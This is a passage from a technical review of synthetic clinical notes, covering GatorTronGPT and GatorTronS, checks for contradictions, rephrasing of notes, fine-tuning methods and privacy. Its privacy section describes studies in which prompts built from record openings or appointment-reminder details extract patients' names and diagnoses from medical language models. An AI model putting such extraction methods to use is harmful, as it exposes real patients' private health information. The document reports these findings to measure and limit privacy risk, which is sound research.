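Physicians cannot read 20 billion words, so a collection of that size needs software to look for errors. One useful check would compare drugs with diagnoses, using a table of accepted uses and known dangers. The software should compare each drug with both the diagnosis beside it and the patient's entire problem list. On GatorTronGPT's problem list, the first comparison would flag the heart drugs under bipolar disorder and the fentanyl under varicose veins. The second would miss the fentanyl, because the patient also has joint pain, but it would catch the carvedilol given to someone with asthma.

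Wu and colleagues propose checking medications against conditions as future work. Such a check would raise false alarms, since doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for unapproved uses and real notes often leave out a diagnosis. Running it on real notes as well would show how many flags to expect from ordinary documentation.

The order of events is easier to check when the generator records it separately. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes an NHS England system that first writes a patient's journey through the hospital as a list of dated events, then writes a note for each event. Software checks that no event has an earlier time stamp than the one before it. This check would not catch a confused sequence of events within a note. GatorTronGPT's notes have placeholders for dates, so a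 checker would have to work from words such as "subsequently" and "today".

Software can find contradictions in a note by splitting it into single statements and comparing them. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes rules for numbers, negation, timing and conditions that cannot occur together. The paper uses these rules to compare a summary with a patient's record, but they could also be used to compare the statements within an invented note.

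A language model can also look for contradictions directly, though older models did this poorly. In one test from *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 79% of the general documents that contained a contradiction, but also 30% of those without one. If 100 notes in a collection of 1,000 contained a contradiction, a checker with these error rates would flag 79 of them, along with about 270 notes that had none.

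Researchers should measure a checker's error rates on clinical notes before anyone relies on it. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) offers a way to do this with invented notes. Its generator inserts known types of contradiction, such as a changed dose, a reversed negation or an impossible time, and records where it put them. Researchers can then count how many a checker finds. However, planted errors may be more obvious than the ones a model makes.

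In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, Lehmann and Werthebach (2026) used an AI judge to score 1,019 invented German discharge letters. Their software first chose each patient's details, making the diagnoses depend on age and sex and putting the dates in a sensible order, and Gemini 3.7 Flash then wrote the letter. On a scale from 1 to 5, the letters averaged 3.42 for consistency over time, compared with 3.86 for a set of German letters that medical experts had adapted by hand and 4.98 for real American discharge notes. The invented letters were further behind on clinical correctness and completeness. Choosing consistent facts in advance therefore did not guarantee a consistent letter. A generator designed for realism might do better, since Lehmann and Werthebach wanted difficult test cases more than realism, and the scores fell as they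 made the cases stranger.

Some systems therefore check both the facts and the writing. In *MedSynth* (2025), a judge model checks that the symptoms, tests, diagnosis and treatment suit the disease before another model writes the note. In the NHS England system, a model compares each finished note with the planned journey and corrects the note where necessary. The plan makes an invented note easier to check, much as a source does for a grounded note. Poulett and colleagues do not report how many errors the comparison found.

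They found that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, an error that no check of a single note would catch. The allergy is plausible for one patient but not for a whole hospital, so the team now draws each patient's allergies at random according to how common they are in the population.

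## Using invented notes as training data

Peng and colleagues generated most of their invented notes to train another model, GatorTronS, which analyses clinical text rather than writing it. When trained on at least 5 billion invented words, GatorTronS scored slightly higher on all eight benchmarks than a model of the same design trained mostly on real notes, even though GatorTronGPT's passages generally lacked clinical logic.

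### Why illogical notes can help

GatorTronS uses BERT, an older design for models that classify or mark up text. In the first stage of training, software hides some words in a passage and the model learns to predict them from the words on either side. To do this well, it mostly has to learn how clinical language works, such as which abbreviations go together and how clinicians record that a symptom is absent.

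GatorTronGPT's problem list, for example, puts a fentanyl patch under varicose veins. The treatment is wrong, but the entry has a drug name, a brand name in brackets, a strength and a unit, in the order that real medication lists use. A model trained to fill in gaps in such entries can learn to recognize similar ones in real notes. It may also learn to associate fentanyl with varicose veins. That would be harmful if the model were used to suggest treatments, but it hardly matters if the model is used to find drug names.

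In the second stage, researchers train the model on real text that people have labelled for one task. The labels supply the correct answers, so the invented notes only have to prepare the model for this training.

### What GatorTronS achieved

Peng and colleagues trained versions of GatorTronS on 1, 5, 10 and 20 billion words of invented notes. They compared these with GatorTron, their earlier model trained mostly on real notes from Florida. Every model in the table has 345 million parameters.

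| Clinical training text | Finding problems, treatments and tests (F1) | Rating how similar two sentences are (correlation with human ratings) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 billion real words | 0.792 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| 1 billion invented words | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| 5 billion invented words | 0.799 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 10 billion invented words | 0.793 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
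| 20 billion invented words | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.885 |

The model trained on 1 billion invented words scored below GatorTron on six of the eight benchmarks, while the one trained on 5 billion scored higher than GatorTron on all eight. Going from 5 to 20 billion words raised five scores, lowered two and left one unchanged, with no change larger than about 0.01.

GatorTronS's lead over GatorTron is also small, at most 0.019 with 20 billion words. The published tables give one score per model without confidence intervals, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the lead. In the table's first column, the score falls and then rises again as the amount of text grows, which suggests that chance can easily shift a score by 0.01.

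The comparison doesn't include a model trained on only 5 billion words of real notes, so it doesn't show that one invented word is worth 16 real ones. Five billion real words might have been enough too, since a model of this size can learn only a limited amount. The invented text also depended on real text, because GatorTronGPT had already learned from 82 billion words of Florida notes.

According to University of Florida and NVIDIA's *GatorTronS overview*, the training text of the released version includes 22 billion invented words, 6.1 billion words from the medical research database PubMed, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and 0.5 billion from real MIMIC-III notes. GatorTron was trained on almost the same PubMed, Wikipedia and MIMIC-III text, but it made up a smaller share of the total. Real MIMIC-III notes were about 1.6% of the training text for GatorTronS and 0.5% for GatorTron. The seeds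 for the invented notes also came from MIMIC-III, as did the sentences in the benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another. GatorTronS may therefore have had an advantage on that benchmark because it was better adapted to the style of MIMIC-III's hospital notes.

### Variety or sampling noise

Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why so little invented text was enough. First, real notes are very repetitive, so 82 billion words of them contain far less information than would be expected from that many words. Second, the invented notes are more varied. They contained 40.43 million distinct tokens, compared with 4.82 million in a random sample of real notes with about the same number of words. They also contained 416.35 million distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, compared with 62.51 million.

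These tokens are presumably whole strings of characters, including numbers, misspellings and words run together. They can't be the word fragments that language models work with, because a model usually has only tens of thousands of those (GatorTronS has 50,000). English, including medical terms, has far fewer than 40 million words, so many of the strings are probably not words.

In a count of distinct tokens, a string that occurs once counts as much as a word that occurs a million times. The invented text has 35.6 million more distinct tokens than the real sample. If each of these extra tokens occurred once, they would make up 0.18% of the text (35.6 million ÷ 20 billion), or about one in every 560 words, which is less than one per passage.

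GatorTronGPT's high sampling temperature makes nonexistent drug names likely. The model builds rare words from several fragments, so one wrong fragment can produce such a name, and top-p sampling doesn't exclude every wrong fragment.

Entropy is a better measure of variety here because it takes frequency into account:

H = −∑ p(w) × log p(w), over all distinct tokens w

Here p(w) is the share of the text that consists of token w. A token that occurs once in 20 billion words adds almost nothing to the sum. Peng and colleagues report an entropy of 4.97 for the invented text and 4.95 for the real notes. They don't give the unit, but the two are almost equally varied by this measure.

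The extra token pairs are harder to explain as noise. A string that occurs once can create at most two new pairs, so 35.6 million such strings could account for at most about 71 million of the 354 million extra pairs. The rest are ordinary words in new combinations, or pairs containing odd strings that occur more than once. Some of the new combinations may be useful phrases and others abrupt changes of subject, but the count does not distinguish between them.

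An experiment with research abstracts shows how misleading a count of distinct words can be. In *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023) gave three sizes of the base model GPT-Neo the first five words of each of 500,000 PubMed abstracts and had them continue the text. GatorTronGPT generated its notes in a similar way.

| | Distinct words | Words that occur once | Words that occur more than once |
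|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 810,829 | 420,951 | 389,878 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 1,834,958 | 1,482,751 | 352,207 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 1,292,574 | 968,553 | 324,021 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 1,213,606 | 904,344 | 309,262 |

All three models seem to have a richer vocabulary than the human authors, but a poorer one when words that occur only once are excluded, although their texts were also 7 to 10% shorter in total. Many of the smallest model's one-off words were not recognizable words. The excess of one-off words shrank as the models grew, so GatorTronGPT, with at least 5 billion parameters, may have produced fewer of them per page. However, its temperature was unusually high, and temperature also affects vocabulary. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares generated English and Czech texts at temperatures of 0 and 1. The vocabulary was at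 least as varied at 1 as at 0 for every model in both languages, except DeepSeek in Czech.

The invented notes may still vary more than real ones in useful ways, because real notes repeat whole paragraphs and GatorTronGPT would rarely do that. Researchers could test this by counting only the tokens that occur several times. They could also train GatorTronS on notes generated at a lower temperature and see whether its scores fall.

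### Rephrasing a million notes

Instructed models can also produce training text by rewriting real notes. The result is a grounded note, with the original as its source.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three instructed models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rephrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. The prompt asked for a diverse paraphrase in high-quality clinical English. The models rewrote the notes once as whole notes and once in chunks of about 150 words, and produced 9.1 billion words in total.

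The team then trained classifiers on either real or rephrased notes, and tested each on the same kind of note. The rephrased notes worked about as well as the real ones on three tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether the patient would return within 30 days, and which of 369 payment groups the stay belonged to. For deaths, the notes that Llama rewrote whole gave an AUROC of 0.874, which is within the confidence interval for real notes (0.858 to 0.888). AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. Predictions like this depend on how ill the patient is overall, which is usually clear from many parts of a note.

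Diagnosis coding depends much more on detail. The classifier has to choose every code that applies to a hospital stay from 7,942 codes in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and one sentence may decide whether a code applies. With real notes, the F1 score was 0.564. With notes rewritten whole, it fell to between 0.452 and 0.522, depending on the model. Rewriting the notes in chunks raised it to between 0.519 and 0.549.

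To see what the models had lost or added, Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to split 25 notes into single facts and compare the two versions. Low precision here means unsupported statements, and low recall means omissions. These are the results for the five notes with more than 2,000 words:

| | Precision | Recall | Facts per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
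| Llama, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

When Llama rewrote a long note as a whole, it left out more than two thirds of the facts. Rewriting it in chunks prevented most of this loss but led to more false statements, because a model that sees only 150 words may guess at something the note explains elsewhere. A seemingly small drop in Llama's precision, combined with many more facts per note, raised the number of unsupported facts from about 10 to about 39 per note. These figures are rough because they come from only five notes and an AI judge that makes mistakes, but they fit the results for diagnosis coding.

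One member of the team also sorted the false statements by type. Most came from misreading the clinical context. One note described a likely stroke as confirmed, and another said occupational therapy had cleared a patient for discharge when physical therapy had done so. Other errors involved measurements or time. One note gave a breathing rate of 142 a minute when that number was the patient's blood pressure, and another described a current smoker as a former smoker. The models also made things up. One replaced a removed name with "Mr. John Doe", and another wrote that a patient had received iron supplements when the original mentioned only an iron test.

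Despite these errors, the rephrased notes were useful when added to real ones. Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked versions to the real training notes for diagnosis coding and tested the classifier on real notes. The overall F1 rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 codes that each occurred just 10 times in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104, which is still poor. This gain probably came from training on several wordings of the few examples of each rare code.

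The team also fed the rewritten notes back to the models for five rounds. Readmission predictions stayed about as accurate, but diagnosis coding gradually got worse.

None of GatorTronS's benchmarks involves choosing diagnosis codes for a whole hospital stay. Training a classifier to do this on invented notes would require codes that match the notes, but the codes GatorTronGPT writes are unreliable. In its problem list, for example, "Bone Pain Arthritis" has the code 333.90, which stands for a movement disorder.

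### Invented records that follow one patient

GatorTronGPT's passages are also not connected to each other, so they can't be used to test software that summarizes a whole hospital stay. The NHS England system that Poulett and colleagues describe can produce suitable records because it plans a patient's journey through the hospital before writing any notes. The team has released records for 50 adults and 20 children, with about 20 to 50 notes per patient.

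The system first takes basic details such as age and sex from a UK adaptation of Synthea, a program that simulates patient populations. It picks a reason for admission from a list the team chose by hand. GPT-4o then adds a medical history, current medications and a length of stay, and writes a short outline of the patient's journey through the stay. It adds staff, findings and decisions later, because asking for every detail at once made the journeys worse. For long stays, GPT-4o often stopped early and offered to continue, so the team added another prompt to detect unfinished journeys.

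GPT-4o writes the note for each event using the patient's details and all the events so far. Each member of staff has a writing style, such as full sentences or bullet points, that stays the same throughout the patient's stay. Software then adds abbreviations and typing errors, with a different error rate for each member of staff. The team can choose how much of this noise to add, or leave it out, whereas GatorTronGPT's odd strings are a side effect of sampling.

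Poulett and colleagues changed the system repeatedly after clinicians pointed out problems, such as notes that were too long or a case of sepsis with no identified cause. However, no clinician has validated the released notes, and a version with that review is still to come. The team also warns that the notes may describe mostly average cases and that a patient's condition may be inconsistent between notes. A few thousand notes at most are far too few to pretrain a model such as GatorTronS, but they can be enough to test one. The system leaves out the discharge summary so that a summarization tool can write it from the other notes and a clinician can compare the result with the planned journey.

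### Missed identifiers and memorization

Privacy is the main reason to use invented notes, but GatorTronGPT was trained on real ones. At the error rate measured in tests, de-identification would miss about 0.24% of the identifying details in those notes. If each of the 290 million notes the team collected had contained just one such detail, about 700,000 would have remained.

A missed name becomes a risk when the model memorizes it and can later reproduce it. If a passage appears many times in training, its tokens can become so probable that the first few words are enough to make the model generate the rest. Clinical notes are especially prone to this because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. Removing exact duplicates, as Peng and colleagues did, reduces the repetition, but a copied sentence with one changed word would remain.

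Training on medical text can increase memorization considerably. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether they reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest. Me-LLaMA, whose training data included MIMIC-III, did so for 15.32% of the MIMIC-III notes tested, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2, the general model it was built on. Temperature had little effect on memorization, so GatorTronGPT's high temperature may not offer much protection.

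Training a model further for another purpose doesn't necessarily remove what it has memorized. Li and colleagues compared the passages that the medical model Meditron reproduced before and after further training on exam questions. When prompted with long openings of medical guidelines, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that at least one of them reproduced.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, with the identifying details left in. When they gave it the beginnings of those records, it reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. They then read 200 of the outputs and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, 23 of which gave only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive items, such as histories of drug use and details about relatives, which ordinary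 de-identification isn't designed to remove.

Someone seeking information about a patient would rarely have the beginning of that patient's note, so Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what a model reveals to people who know less in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 192 American family practices, again with names and dates left in. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

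The model did little better than chance at revealing diagnoses when the prompt contained only public facts such as age and occupation. The team then added the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, most of which could appear in an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 tokens in a row from that patient's real notes. Among the generated notes that mentioned the condition, the AUROC for telling which patients had it was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To rule out good guessing as the explanation, the team also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, and the AUROC for HIV was 0.32 lower for them.

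About 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases that were not private, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Of the passages that revealed something about a particular patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copying text from one note into later ones made memorization worse.

GatorTronGPT's risk should be lower than these figures suggest, because placeholders replaced nearly all names and dates in its training notes. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test de-identified notes, and they point out that a patient's occupation, family and medical history can still identify them after names are removed. Peng and colleagues recommend testing how often GatorTronGPT reveals identifying details and whether anyone could use its output to identify real patients.

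### What invented text protects

People who receive only the invented notes can't ask GatorTronGPT about a particular patient, which rules out the kind of attack that Ronaghi and colleagues tested. The seeds for the large collection came from a Boston hospital whose notes were not in the Florida training data, so they should be less likely to trigger a memorized Florida note than that note's own opening. The physicians' test carried more of this risk because its seeds came from real Florida notes. However, every passage in the large collection begins with a few words from a real, de-identified MIMIC-III note.

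GatorTronS is also less likely to reveal patients' names than a model that writes notes. Ronaghi and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to recover names and conditions from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III had little success.

Generated text can reveal information about the training data even to someone without access to the model. *The Canary's Echo* studies this with "canaries", distinctive texts that researchers plant in the training data. An attacker who sees only the generated text then tries to infer which canaries the model was trained on. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, explains that this can work even if the model never repeats a canary, because memorized text slightly changes how often certain sequences of words occur. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers train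 a second model on the generated text and look for traces of the canaries in that model. They can use it to compare the risks of releasing a model and releasing only its output.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025) points out that such attacks give only a lower limit on how much can leak, since a better attack might find more. A guaranteed upper limit requires a method such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record.

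Rephrased notes don't protect privacy, because each one retells a real patient's history. Liu and colleagues say that rephrasing "forfeits privacy protection", and they ran the three models on local, secure computers. The NHS England system avoids this problem by using no real patient data at any stage. It combines common British first names and surnames at random, so an invented patient can share a real person's name only by coincidence.

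## Adding instructions

A grounded note must take its facts from a source, but a seed contains no instruction to do so. A researcher could give GatorTronGPT the transcript of a visit followed by the heading "History of present illness". But hospital records rarely contain a conversation followed by the note a doctor wrote from it, so the model's training data would have included few examples of this pattern, if any. The model might continue the conversation instead of writing the history. Even if it wrote one, the details might come from what is common among similar patients rather than from the transcript.

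### Base and chat models on the same visits

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, tested both kinds of model on this task before going on to preference training. They used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which Meta released as a base model and as an instructed version called the chat model. Each model received the transcript of an outpatient visit and a request for one section of the note, either the subjective section, which covers what the patient reports, or the assessment and plan. The 20 test transcripts came from ACI-BENCH, a public collection of 207 visits scripted by people with medical expertise.

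The base model scored 0.033 on ROUGE-1 for the subjective section and 0.010 for the assessment and plan. The chat model scored 0.359 and 0.454. ROUGE-1 counts matches even on words such as "the" and "patient", so almost any English paragraph about a patient should score more than 0.010. The base model probably often wrote almost nothing, or something that wasn't a note.

The reference notes came from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the chat model may have scored higher partly because it writes like another instructed model. This can explain only a little of the gap, because the chat model also did far better in the team's first experiments, which used ACI-BENCH's own notes. In those, the base model scored 0.025 and 0.005, and the chat model scored 0.311 and 0.369.

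Wang and colleagues also continued pretraining both models on 1.2 billion tokens of discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, again with next-token prediction and no requests. Separately, they tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Further training | Base model, subjective | Base model, plan | Chat model, subjective | Chat model, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.359 | 0.454 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
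| SFT | 0.281 | 0.298 | 0.287 | 0.330 |
| Discharge summaries, then SFT | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.362 |

Training on the discharge summaries made the base model somewhat better and the chat model much worse, leaving little difference between them. The team found that the models picked up the style and quirks of discharge summaries but followed requests less well and hallucinated more. By then the training loss was about 0.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 per token, so the models had become very good at predicting discharge summaries, but this helped little with turning a conversation into an outpatient note. GatorTronGPT learned from far more hospital text, but this result gives no reason to expect it could write up a visit without further training.

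### Ratings of plain and instructed models

An instructed model can keep its advantage over a plain one even after researchers train both for the same task. In *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records*, Sivarajkumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write the hospital course from coded data such as diagnoses, test results and drugs. They fine-tuned two Llama models in the same way, one plain and one instructed, each with about 3 billion parameters, so the two differed only in their starting point.

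The team also built its own model, Generative Deep Patient (GDP), in a plain and an instructed version. GDP adds a component to Llama that processes the coded data as a series of numbers over time instead of as text. Two health informatics specialists rated 200 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one.

| | Plain Llama | Instructed Llama | Plain GDP | Instructed GDP |
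|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the patient's facts | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Completeness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Conciseness | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Fluency | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Clinical utility | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The instructed versions did better on every question, but the gain was much larger for utility (0.9 and 0.8 points) than for faithfulness (0.4 and 0.3). Giving the plain model better access to the data raised its faithfulness by 0.5 points, slightly more than starting from an instructed model did. It seems that an instructed model is better at organizing a usable summary, but that its accuracy depends at least as much on its access to the source data as on instruction.

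Sivarajkumar and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for the ratings, and practising clinicians might judge utility differently. ROUGE-L was about 0.075 for both the plain and the instructed Llama, so it hardly reflected the difference in ratings. The plain version of GDP predicted diagnoses and readmissions better than the instructed version, so an instructed model is not the best starting point for every medical task.

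### Supervised fine-tuning step by step

SFT works much like pretraining, but on pairs of a request and a good answer. For a grounded note, the request contains an instruction and the source, and the answer is a note that a clinician or another model wrote from that source. Wang and colleagues used about 680 visits, with two requests for each. The training then goes as follows:

1. The software joins the request and the answer into one text. Call the tokens of the request x₁ to xₘ and those of the answer y₁ to yₙ.
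2. The model gives each token a probability, based on all the tokens before it.
3. The software calculates the loss from the answer alone: L = −(1 ÷ n) × ∑ ln P(yⱼ | x₁ … xₘ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), for j from 1 to n.
4. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next pairs. Wang and colleagues went through all their pairs three times.

The request still influences every prediction, because each probability in the formula depends on it, but the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the request itself. Wang and colleagues cut requests off at 3,000 tokens and notes at 1,000. If every token counted, three quarters of the loss for the longest visits would come from predicting the instruction and the conversation between doctor and patient. To prevent this, the team labelled each token of the request with −100, which makes the software leave it out of the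 loss.

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to sulfa drugs, and the reference note includes "allergic to sulfa". A model that relies on which allergies are common might favor "penicillin" and give "sulfa" a probability of only 0.1, for a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it learns to use the transcript and raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. SFT therefore rewards taking facts from the source whenever the source contains them.

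During training, the model always continues from the reference note, even where it would have written something else, so it gets no practice continuing after its own mistakes.

In Wang and colleagues' test, SFT raised the base model's scores but lowered the chat model's. Meta had already trained the chat model to follow requests, and SFT on about 680 visits, most of them synthetic, may have undone some of that training. The team also found that notes were too wordy after SFT, which lowers ROUGE scores that account for precision.

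### Continuing a note or writing a discharge summary

*BioMamba* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of SFT on two tasks. It fine-tuned Mamba2, a family of general base models with a different internal design from GPT-3's, on about 33,000 examples from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. In note completion, the model continues a note from its first half, which is close to what a base model already does. In discharge generation, it writes the discharge sections of a note from sections about the admission.

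For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, SFT raised ROUGE-1 from 5.33% to 9.99% on discharge generation (an 87% increase) and from 5.61% to 7.93% on note completion (41%). The scores are low partly because they measure recall and the model could write only 128 tokens, while half a discharge note is usually much longer. The three smaller models also improved more on discharge generation than on note completion. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, improved slightly less on discharge generation (26%) than on note completion (29%), mainly because it already scored 7.04% on discharge generation before SFT.

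The team also continued pretraining Mamba2, mostly on PubMed abstracts, to produce BioMamba. This improved scores much less than SFT did. After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter BioMamba scored 10.11% on discharge generation and 8.11% on note completion.

One example in the paper shows what SFT changed. The first half of a note stops partway through a physical examination, after "HEART: RRR", where RRR means regular rate and rhythm. The plain Mamba2 model continued with "LUNGS: RRR", then "ABDOMEN: RRR", "URINARY: RRR" and finally "DIAPER: RRR". This output follows the note's pattern of a heading and an abbreviation, but RRR applies only to the heart. The team used greedy decoding, which makes such loops more likely.

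After SFT, the same model wrote that the lungs were clear, the abdomen was soft and not tender, and the limbs were warm. This reads like a real examination, but the model had no access to the doctor's findings, so in this patient's record these would be hallucinations. The real note mentions a surgical scar and a dialysis catheter in the abdomen, and the printed part of the model's version mentions neither.

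Software also compared the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter models' discharge sections with the admission text. It flagged 7.0% to 9.4% of them as contradictory, depending on the model and the sampling method. Yue and colleagues present this as a rough substitute for a clinician's review. The check looks only for contradictions, so it would miss a made-up normal finding that the admission text doesn't mention.

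### Examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters requires a lot of memory, so Wang and colleagues used a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train less than 1% as many. A language model's parameters are mostly large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. It multiplies their product by a fixed scaling factor and adds the result to W. The team gave B 8 columns and A 8 rows. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while B and A together contain 80,000, about 0.3% as many.

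Putting a few examples in the prompt requires no training. Wang and colleagues did this with Gemini to get reference notes in a consistent format. Instructions alone left small differences between the notes, so they revised the instructions and added one example note.

The disadvantage is that the examples make every prompt longer. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, gave GPT-4 five examples of a hospital course and the matching discharge instructions. Their hospital courses averaged 552 words and the instructions 113, so five pairs would add about 3,300 words to each prompt. That is a serious problem for a model such as GatorTronGPT, because nearly 15% of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries exceed its input limit even without examples.

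### Soft prompts for GatorTronGPT

GatorTronGPT's developers had suggested P-tuning as a way to control its writing, and researchers at the University of Florida soon tried it. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 6,144 of them in the larger GatorTronGPT. P-tuning adds a soft prompt, which consists of extra lists that don't correspond to any word. *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines* (2023) represents the soft prompt as a table with p rows, placed before the n rows for the input's tokens. The soft prompt's numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to make the reference answers more probable but leaves the model itself unchanged.

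A soft prompt works like an instruction, but it is learned rather than written, and people can't read it. It covers only the task it was trained for. The Florida researchers trained a separate soft prompt for each of seven tasks, all with the same copy of GatorTronGPT. A hospital could switch between them easily, but a doctor could not ask for a shorter plan or a different format unless someone had trained a prompt that allowed it.

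In *Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Encounter Dialogues Using Large Language Model* (2024), Lyu, Peng and colleagues trained soft prompts to make GatorTronGPT turn short conversations into note sections. The conversations averaged about 100 words and the sections about 40. The soft prompt worked best with 128 vectors, which contain about 790,000 numbers in total. During training, an additional network produced these numbers, which brought the trained parameters to 302 million, only about 1.5% of the model's 20 billion.

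| Training examples | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.190 |
| 100 | 0.301 |
| 200 | 0.316 |
| 1,201 | 0.363 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 examples. With all 1,201, GatorTronGPT did slightly better than T5-Large (0.343), an older general model that the team fine-tuned in full, and its training took less than half as long. But T5-Large has only 770 million parameters, so this comparison doesn't show that soft prompts are better than fine-tuning. The smaller GatorTronGPT, with 5 billion parameters, scored 0.336.

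For this task, Lyu and colleagues always selected the most probable token, whereas the invented notes were generated at a temperature of 1.2. One sample shows why precise wording matters. The patient was not allergic to any medicines, which GatorTronGPT reported as "no known drug allergies", but T5-Large wrote "no known allergies", which also covers foods and latex.

The same group gave GatorTronGPT a harder task in a public competition, which Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe in *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"*. The model had to write the hospital course and the discharge instructions from the other parts of a MIMIC-IV record. The team combined a soft prompt with a written instruction and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried shortening the input. GatorTron, their model for analysing text, listed the problems, treatments and tests in some sections, and only the most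 relevant sections stayed in full. These are the average scores of the 20-billion-parameter model on eight automatic measures:

| | Whole text | Shortened input |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.259 |
| Soft prompt | 0.208 | 0.289 |

Shortening the input raised the score by 0.07 to 0.08, more than the 0.02 to 0.03 gained by using a soft prompt instead of fine-tuning.

Three clinicians rated 25 of the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged 3.36 for the hospital course and 3.29 for the discharge instructions. Completeness was lower for the hospital course, at 2.48, and the overall comparison with the real text was poor for both, at 1.41 and 1.79 respectively. In the hospital course printed in the paper, the model introduces the patient and then lists seven problems as headings, including a heart attack, with nothing under any of them. The model had learned the format of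 a hospital course but, at least in this case, left out what happened to the patient.

### Facts that are missing from the source

SFT, soft prompts and examples in the prompt all lead a model to imitate reference texts. Clinicians who write those texts include facts that the model's source doesn't contain, because they have met the patient, read the rest of the record and perhaps changed a prescription just before discharge.

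In 2024, Hegselmann and colleagues measured how common this is. They compared 100 sets of doctor-written discharge instructions from MIMIC-IV with the hospital course in the same patient's record. Two sixth-year medical students marked every statement that the hospital course did not support, except for general medical advice. They found 286 such statements, nearly three per patient. Of these, 52 were about medical conditions, 35 were about times, and only 15 contradicted the hospital course.

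Most of these statements are not mistakes by the doctors. Many may have been supported by parts of the record that the students did not see, so the count overstates how much the doctors added. However, a model that receives only the hospital course could not have derived these facts from its input.

In the sulfa allergy example, the model could reduce its loss by using the transcript. If the source doesn't contain the fact, the model can only learn how common it is. Suppose 30% of the reference texts for patients with pneumonia tell them to take antibiotics for five more days, and the sources never mention how long to take them. The loss is lowest when the model gives this advice a probability of 0.3 for every such patient. If the software samples from the model's probabilities, about three in ten patients would get the advice, whatever their doctors had decided.

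To see whether better references would help, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported statements in the 100 texts. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned texts. They also gave GPT-4 five original examples, five cleaned examples, or no examples. Each model wrote instructions for the same 20 patients.

| | Hallucinations per patient | Missing key facts per patient |
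|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original texts | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned texts | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

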